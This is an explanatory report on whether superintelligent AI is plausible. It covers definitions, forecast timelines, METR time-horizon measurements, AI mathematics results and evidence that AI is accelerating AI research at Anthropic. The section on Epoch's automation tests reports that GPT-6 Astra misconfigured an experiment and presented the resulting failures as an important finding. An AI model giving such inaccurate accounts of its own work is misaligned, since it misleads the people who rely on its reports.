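# Whether superintelligent AI is plausible, and why some leaders underestimate the disruption it could bring

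## What do "superintelligence" and "directionally plausible" mean?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to persuasion. Nobody has built such a system, but some companies are trying to. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of very fast AI progress, notes that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AI of roughly human ability within five years, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said the company was aiming for superintelligence.

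Some researchers conclude that governments and companies should plan for superintelligence now, and that many leaders give it less weight than the evidence warrants. Others think superintelligence is a remote prospect, or that even very capable AI would change society slowly. They disagree about the evidence and also about what the terms mean. Two people arguing over whether "AGI" will arrive by 2030 may have quite different machines in mind.

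### The main definitions

The statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a lizard, then a much more expensive one to match a baby, and then, for a little more money, one to match a baby Newton. They would educate the last machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a bigger and cheaper one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow.

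Three years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, called the machine "ultraintelligent" and defined it as one that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, its successors could do better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Some later quotations omit this condition, but Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* keeps it.

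"Superintelligence" is now the standard term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The definition applies regardless of what the intellect is made of or whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, although they can do things no individual can. Bostrom argued that they are not intellects and that they are worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* kept the substance of the definition, describing an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which excludes a chess program however well it plays.

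Writers differ a good deal on how much "greatly" means. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defines a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets a much lower bar. It requires a system to exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional.

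Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a more modest idea than superintelligence, is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Definitions of AGI also vary, and some require only the ability of an average person, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the forecaster says which definition they are using.

Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to mean AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wanted a more inclusive term than AGI or superintelligence, one that did not presuppose a particular kind of system. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition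 misunderstood it. This may be partly because businesses often use "transformation" for much smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) considers AI surveillance that could permanently change how well authoritarian governments suppress dissent, and concludes that even this falls far short of an industrial revolution.

Two further milestones from the AI Futures Project recur in recent forecasts. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) roughly when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than keep the best human team in the world and have no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could therefore automate all white-collar work.

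Suppose a developer owns a system that chooses, runs and interprets AI experiments better than any human team, but misreads medical scans and negotiates badly. That system is a SAR but not TED-AI, and with enough gaps like these it is not AGI either. It could still matter more than a system without such gaps, because its owner could use it to develop a successor.

### Four claims that people run together

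Someone who says "superintelligence is coming" may mean only that no law of nature rules it out. They may mean that it is likely enough to arrive within a planning period, such as the ten or twenty years over which a government plans power grids and schools, that the plan should account for it. They may be predicting a date. Or they may mean that superintelligence would disrupt jobs, markets and states soon after it appeared.

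"Directionally plausible" means that the evidence points toward superintelligence being possible and likely enough to plan for, though its date and details are unknown. A person can accept this and still reject every existing forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. A long stall in AI progress would count against the claim.

People do accept some of these claims without the others. In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but would have been surprised to see it within three decades. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a sceptical paper, El Louadi (2025) grants that the intelligence explosion is "an elegant theoretical possibility" but denies that any evidence so far makes it a near-term prospect. Some of that evidence soon became outdated. In November 2025, El Louadi found no sign that AI was speeding up its own development; a year later, Lifland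 and colleagues were working from an outside estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. It is still coherent to accept that an intelligence explosion is possible while denying that it is a near-term prospect.

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. His failed prediction does not show that such a machine is impossible, but it does bear on how likely one is, because it follows a pattern of optimistic predictions about AI that failed. Chalmers conceded that a long run of such failures should make people revise their prior beliefs "in significant ways".

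Disruption has to be argued for separately because a system can exist for some time before it changes much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the time until somebody develops a system with given abilities from the time until it affects the physical world. Between the two, firms have to buy the system, reorganise around it and satisfy their regulators. Vinge, who helped popularise the idea of a sudden break, thought that progress without superhuman intellect would yield only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Whether superintelligence would be properly absorbed depends as much on institutions as on the technology.

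### Is superintelligence possible?

The usual argument that human-level AI is possible starts from the brain. Every organ that biologists have studied is a system of parts that obey physical laws, and the brain appears to be no exception. Chalmers argues that if engineers could simulate those parts closely enough, the simulation would behave roughly as a brain does, and human-level AI would exist. The argument only has to show that a machine can do what a brain does, so it doesn't depend on anyone building AI this way.

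Several philosophers and scientists have resisted this argument. Roger Penrose held that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary algorithm captures, and Hubert Dreyfus that human thought is not a matter of following rules. Chalmers replies that engineers could still build an artificial system that used the same processes. John Searle argued that a machine could produce all the right behaviour and still understand nothing. That may not matter much for planning, because a system that produced superintelligent research and strategy would change the world whether or not it understood them. The argument would fail, however, if something non-physical steered the brain and no machine could reproduce it. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as closed.

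A related argument holds that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. This argument is weaker than it looks, because anyone who asks how hard intelligence is to produce must live on a planet where it evolved, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. We can therefore infer little about the difficulty from the fact that it happened on Earth.

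The argument so far reaches only human-level intelligence, and some ways of making minds would go no further. Parents can produce human-level intelligence but have no way to raise the level, and simulating a brain more accurately would only give a better copy of that brain. Chalmers argues that most other methods, including machine learning, are "extendible", meaning that engineers who have a working method can usually improve it. For AI to stop at the human level, either evolution must have happened to stop at or near the best possible mind, or human engineers must be able to match their own intelligence but not exceed it. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible, and there is no known physical reason to believe either. Machines don't have to fit inside a skull or run on about 20 watts, as brains do.

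The largest supercomputers have also passed two earlier estimates of the brain's raw processing power. Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get an upper estimate of roughly 10^17 operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec calculated 10^14 from the known workings of the retina. But matching the brain also takes the right software, which Chalmers in 2010 thought was the main bottleneck. The case that superintelligence is possible is strong, but it doesn't establish a date. Chalmers claimed only "within centuries" in his own version of the argument for human-level AI.

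Another objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could keep gaining. Psychologists dispute whether a single general factor lies behind human test scores. Even if one does, abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines. It is also unclear what scale to measure intelligence on. Chalmers admits that if intelligence explodes on one scale, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it does not.

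Superintelligence can still be defined without a single scale of intelligence. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky defines it as something that beats all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain, except where humans can already reach the best possible performance. For example, it never loses at noughts and crosses, but it cannot beat a competent player.

Chalmers reworks the intelligence explosion along similar lines. Take a capacity G that feeds on itself, such as programming, where a more able system can build systems that are more able again. Take another capacity H that people care about for its own sake, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. If engineers can build a system with more G than they have themselves, and if enough extra G always brings some extra H, then both will grow, and nobody has had to measure intelligence. (Whether programming really does feed on itself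 strongly enough is a question about how AI research works.)

The objection does seriously weaken a different inference, from some abilities to all of them. A system might outdo every mathematician at proofs and still manage a hospital poorly. Chalmers himself finds runaway growth in scientific ability easier to believe in than runaway growth in happiness, and he expects wisdom to track measured intelligence less closely than calculation does. So rapid progress in mathematics or code is evidence for superintelligence only to the extent that it carries over to other fields or helps researchers make progress in them.

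### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. The most useful timelines spread probability over many years, and forecasters usually report three points from the spread. The 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile are the years by which they think the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. Someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that the milestone will never arrive has no 90th percentile.

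People tend to quote the median alone, which can mislead badly. Here are two invented forecasters, A and B, who at the end of 2026 give these chances that superintelligence will have arrived:

| By the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | under 1% |
| 2031 | 25% | 2% |
| 2035 | 40% | 10% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2048 | 60% | 90% |
| 2100 | 90% | over 99% |

A and B both have a median of 2040, but A gives a 25% chance that superintelligence arrives within five years, and B gives 2%. A minister who listened to A would want emergency plans in this parliament, while one who listened to B could reasonably start with a commission of inquiry. A also gives a 40% chance that superintelligence will still be absent after 2048, against B's 10%. Being less certain about the date means putting more weight on early dates as well as late ones.

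Real timelines are often lopsided. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published a forecast, since overtaken by shorter ones, of when AI would be able to do all of an AI developer's coding. Its 10th percentile was mid-2027, its median mid-2032 and its 90th percentile 2085, so the median was five years after the 10th percentile but more than fifty years before the 90th. When a forecast is skewed this way, the most likely year is earlier than the median. Many readers of *AI 2027* confused the two, and Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

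Forecast dates also depend on how AGI is defined and what the forecasters assume. The AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 on one definition and 2116 on another. The answers also shifted a great deal depending on whether the survey named a year and asked for a probability, or the reverse. Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so a reader who expects governments to step in has reason to expect later dates.

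## What do current AI abilities and trends show?

In late 2026 the best AI systems can complete some software jobs that would take a skilled person more than three working days, and they have settled mathematical questions that had been open for over a century. They also produce office work that an employer would send back. Whether these results point toward superintelligence depends on how far progress in software and mathematics spreads to other work.

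### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because it is hard to tell from an ordinary test score what a system could do at work.

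METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates. An AI agent (a model connected to software that lets it use tools and take many steps) then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

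The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is ten hours and k is 1. The agent then has a 50% chance of success on a ten-hour task, about 67% on a five-hour task and 80% on a task of two and a half hours. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about six minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

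People often misread these figures. A ten-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and the agent is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the agent's chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

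The human completion times also come from people new to the task, as a freelancer would be. An employee who already knew the project would often be quicker, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### A doubling time of 3.6 months

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of 228 tasks, gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024.

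By then METR was running out of hard tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warned against taking the latest figure literally, because the test could barely distinguish between the strongest models. The ranges in this table show how the uncertainty grew. The first four rows come from *Time Horizon 1.1* and the last from Cotra.

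| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

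METR then built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. But errors of this kind affect the horizons more than the trend. If METR had doubled every human time by mistake, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time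 changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the human times too short by a growing amount and so distort the trend as well.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, finds that how long METR's tasks take humans is a good guide overall to how hard they are for an AI, though the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

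With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold each year. At that pace, it would grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in 22 months. At the older pace of doubling every seven months, this would take more than three and a half years. Neither pace is guaranteed to continue, and even a system that could complete year-long software projects half the time would not necessarily be superintelligent.

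### Mathematics

Progress in mathematics has been even more striking. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, much sooner than most forecasters had expected. The model also solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models.

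Unlike test questions, open problems have no known answers. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the machine-checked proof and the simpler ones that researchers posted within days. In November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space, as GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

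These results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI can only recombine solutions it saw in training. They also suggest that a system can learn some judgement from tasks that are scored only at the end, because finding a proof requires deciding which approaches are promising long before a checker can confirm the result.

Even so, mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a finished proof line by line and people had already decided which problems were worth solving. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solutions are only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians want.

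### What drives progress, and what could slow it

Progress has come from pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and better agent software. In pretraining, a model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and code. Companies have improved the results with more computation, more data and better algorithms. Researchers often use "effective compute" to mean training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a company triples its training compute and doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, its effective compute rises sixfold.

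Pretraining could slow for lack of chips, electricity or data. Power stations and grid connections can take years to build, so a shortage of electricity would delay new data centres even if companies had enough money and chips. Good human writing accumulates slowly, and a company that has already trained on most of it cannot buy ten times more. AI-written text can add to the supply, but it works best where someone can filter out the mistakes.

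In reinforcement learning, a pretrained model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer, but it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on a supply of tasks that can be scored reliably. Companies could expand it very quickly because it began as a small part of the training budget. Once it takes up a large part, it can only grow about as fast as the budget does, and this alone could slow the trend.

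Models also do better when they use more computation on each answer, by reasoning for longer or trying several approaches. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI ability, fitting different curves to past data and testing how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But companies pay for pretraining once, and they pay for the extra computation on answers every time someone uses the model. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that coding agents can cost as much as $23,000 a day for a single AI researcher.

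Agent software lets a model search files, run code, keep notes and pass work to other agents, and a model with none of these tools could hardly attempt a long project. Once a model has a reasonable set of them, further changes may matter less. When METR moved its tests from one agent system to another, the measured horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Those differences are small compared with the growth in horizons between models. Good software helps a model use the abilities it already has, so it probably cannot sustain that growth by itself.

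All four drivers need money and chips. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the company's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, with data centres supplying about 93% of it. Growth like this cannot last long. After five more yearly doublings, Nvidia's revenue would be nearly $15 trillion a year, close to half the size of today's American economy. Companies can get more computation from each dollar as chips improve, and AI might enlarge the economy enough to pay for further growth. If it doesn't, spending will have to slow within a few years, and progress will probably slow too unless better algorithms make up the difference. AI may help to find those algorithms, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far this is already happening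 at one company.

### Does progress carry over to open-ended work?

The most serious objection to extrapolating from these trends is that AI is improving fastest where answers can be checked. Companies can train a model on millions of scored tasks, and researchers measure its progress on other scored tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that every task in METR's original set could be scored automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Much valuable work is hard to score. Nobody can immediately tell whether a research programme, a merger or a diplomatic strategy was a good idea, and people sometimes still disagree decades later.

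METR has started to test work of this kind. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. On evaluation design, METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this sort to draw a reliable trend line.

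Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A capable junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but would probably notice that the failures were not a real finding.

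A score of 65% does not mean that Epoch can hand over 65% of its work, because someone still has to find and fix the errors in each piece. Hong (2026) tested six models the following month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard. However, Epoch has dropped one task, making basic charts, from its tests because a model can usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

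In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Engineers can test and time such code, so a lack of checkable answers cannot fully explain the gap. Real projects also involve large existing systems, unwritten requirements and colleagues' undocumented knowledge. METR deliberately leaves most of this out of its tasks.

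*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

The comparison is indirect, because Naam estimated what the models would score on METR's tasks from a general index of AI ability. Naam also responds to the objection that some workplace tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not score above 80%.

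A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates supports part of Naam's argument. Fitting a METR-style curve through the middle of each time band gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, but the increase since March implies a doubling every five months. At that pace, in about four years agents would have a 50% chance of completing a year-long research task. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. That last result is shaky because it extends the curve far beyond the tasks measured, but if it is right, agents are taking on harder work much faster than they are becoming dependable.

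If AI's ability at ordinary work grows as fast as its ability on METR's tasks, even a 33-fold gap between the two amounts to a delay of only about 18 months. If it grows much more slowly, the gap will widen and METR's trend will be a poor guide to when superintelligence might arrive. METR's earlier work suggests a delay, since it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. The figures from inside companies cover only a few months and do not yet show which is happening.

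### Reliability and physical work

Reliability matters because long projects consist of many steps. An agent that succeeds at each of ten steps 80% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete the project only 11% of the time. With 99% reliability, it would succeed 90% of the time. Agents can recover from many errors, and Kwa and colleagues attributed much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends on its tasks. But recovery is easiest when a failed test reveals the error, and GPT-6 Astra had no such warning when it mistook a flaw in its own experiment for a discovery.

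METR's software tasks and FrontierMath involve no physical work, so we can learn little from progress on them about robots that could repair a boiler or care for a patient. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* noted in 2025 that AI could fail at simple problems of spatial reasoning and intuitive physics that people solve quickly. Superintelligence, as defined here, covers only cognitive tasks, so it does not require good robots, but in many fields it would still depend on the physical world. If an AI designed a promising drug in an afternoon, someone would still have to make it, and patients in a trial would take just as long to recover or fall ill.

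## Can AI speed up its own development?

If spending on chips slows, AI might keep progress going by finding better algorithms. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. Good's intelligence explosion is an early version of the idea, but the process can start with AI that does only part of a researcher's job.

In November 2026, METR concluded that AI was probably already speeding up progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A month earlier, Google had reported no significant speed-up in its own AI research.

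### The feedback loop

AI researchers make progress largely by trial and error. They think of a change to the training data or method, write code to test it, run the test on their company's chips and interpret the result. Many ideas fail, but the ones that succeed let the company train a better model on the same chips.

If a model can write the code for these tests, the researchers can try more ideas each month, so they find improvements and can train a better model sooner. If the model can also figure out why a test failed, they work even faster.

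At first, the work that only people can do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual pace, research would go only ten times faster. To get past that limit, AI has to take over some of the remaining 10%.

The loop can run through chips and money as well as software. AI can help engineers design better chips, and revenue from AI can pay for more of them, but chip factories take years to build. A loop through software alone could be much faster. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that such a loop could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress once AI automates AI research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that progress could speed up a great deal before most people knew about it, because the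 effort might go into automating AI research rather than the wider economy.

### The condition for acceleration

A feedback loop can also die out. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress accelerates only if the research effort that AI supplies grows fast enough to outweigh this added difficulty.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, simulate this loop with the number of chips held fixed. Work of this kind uses a formula from the economics of research, known as the Jones model:

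g = k × L^λ / S^β

Here S is software efficiency, or how much a company gets out of a given amount of computation, and g is the rate at which S grows. L is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and β is larger when ideas get harder to find more quickly. The key parameter is r = λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

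If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research effort the company gets from the same chips, so L grows in proportion to S. The formula then becomes g = k × S^(λ−β), where k is a new constant. Growth speeds up as S rises only if λ is greater than β. This means r is above 1, so each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. If r is below 1, software still improves, but more and more slowly.

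Small differences in r have large effects. This table assumes that the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months, that λ is 1, and that software is far from its limits.

| r | Doubling total research effort multiplies software efficiency by | Each software doubling takes, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 times as long | about 4,500 years |
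| 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.35 times as long | about 13 years |
| 1.0 | 2 | the same time | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.89 times as long | about 19 months |
| 3.6 | 12 | 0.61 times as long | about 8 months |

Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times more efficient. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, the values in the first and last rows, with a median of 1.2. Their median is above 1, but not by enough to rule out a value below 1.

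The result also depends on how much faster software progress becomes when AI first automates the research, and on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Even a high value of r would not matter much if only two or three doublings were left.

The estimates of r are also weak. Davidson and Houlden relied heavily on earlier estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), as did Eth and Davidson, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. A typical study might compare the number of researchers in a field with the efficiency of its algorithms. But AI companies hired more people and bought more chips over the same years, so it is hard to tell which of the two produced the gains.

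A shortage of chips for experiments could limit how much AI speeds up its own development. If a thousand AI researchers each propose an experiment, but the company has chips for only fifty, the other 950 go untested. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same chips, ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress, and a hundred times the labour gives about 13 times.

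That formula has no ceiling, so it implies that enough labour could make up for almost any shortage of chips. This cannot be true, because some ideas have to be tried at large scale before anyone knows whether they work. If labour is a poorer substitute for chips than the formula assumes, software progress will level off sooner.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models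 for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, a limit that some news coverage left out. For example, the summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

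The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR estimates that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval does not cover every reasonable way of analysing the data. When METR tried alternatives, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Many of the tests also have little room left to show improvement, since Anthropic's newest models already score near the top.

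Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models could fit a single jump when it introduced Mythos, with no change of pace before or after. The unreleased models in METR's data make that explanation hard to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. There could also have been both a jump and a faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched the data well. If Mythos scored higher partly because it was a larger model, the jump is not a sign that research was going faster, and Anthropic could repeat it only by building a still larger model.

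METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, rather than 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life" that this might come soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

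Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This evidence may not have been decisive, since METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain about it. Still, readers can debate the index scores but have to rely largely on METR's judgement about the causes.

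One reason to trust METR's finding is that METR does not seem to have set out to reach it. Mowshowitz says that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. However, METR depends on AI companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises their redactions. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

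The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing ahead of a stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold, but that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

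### How much faster would researchers have to work?

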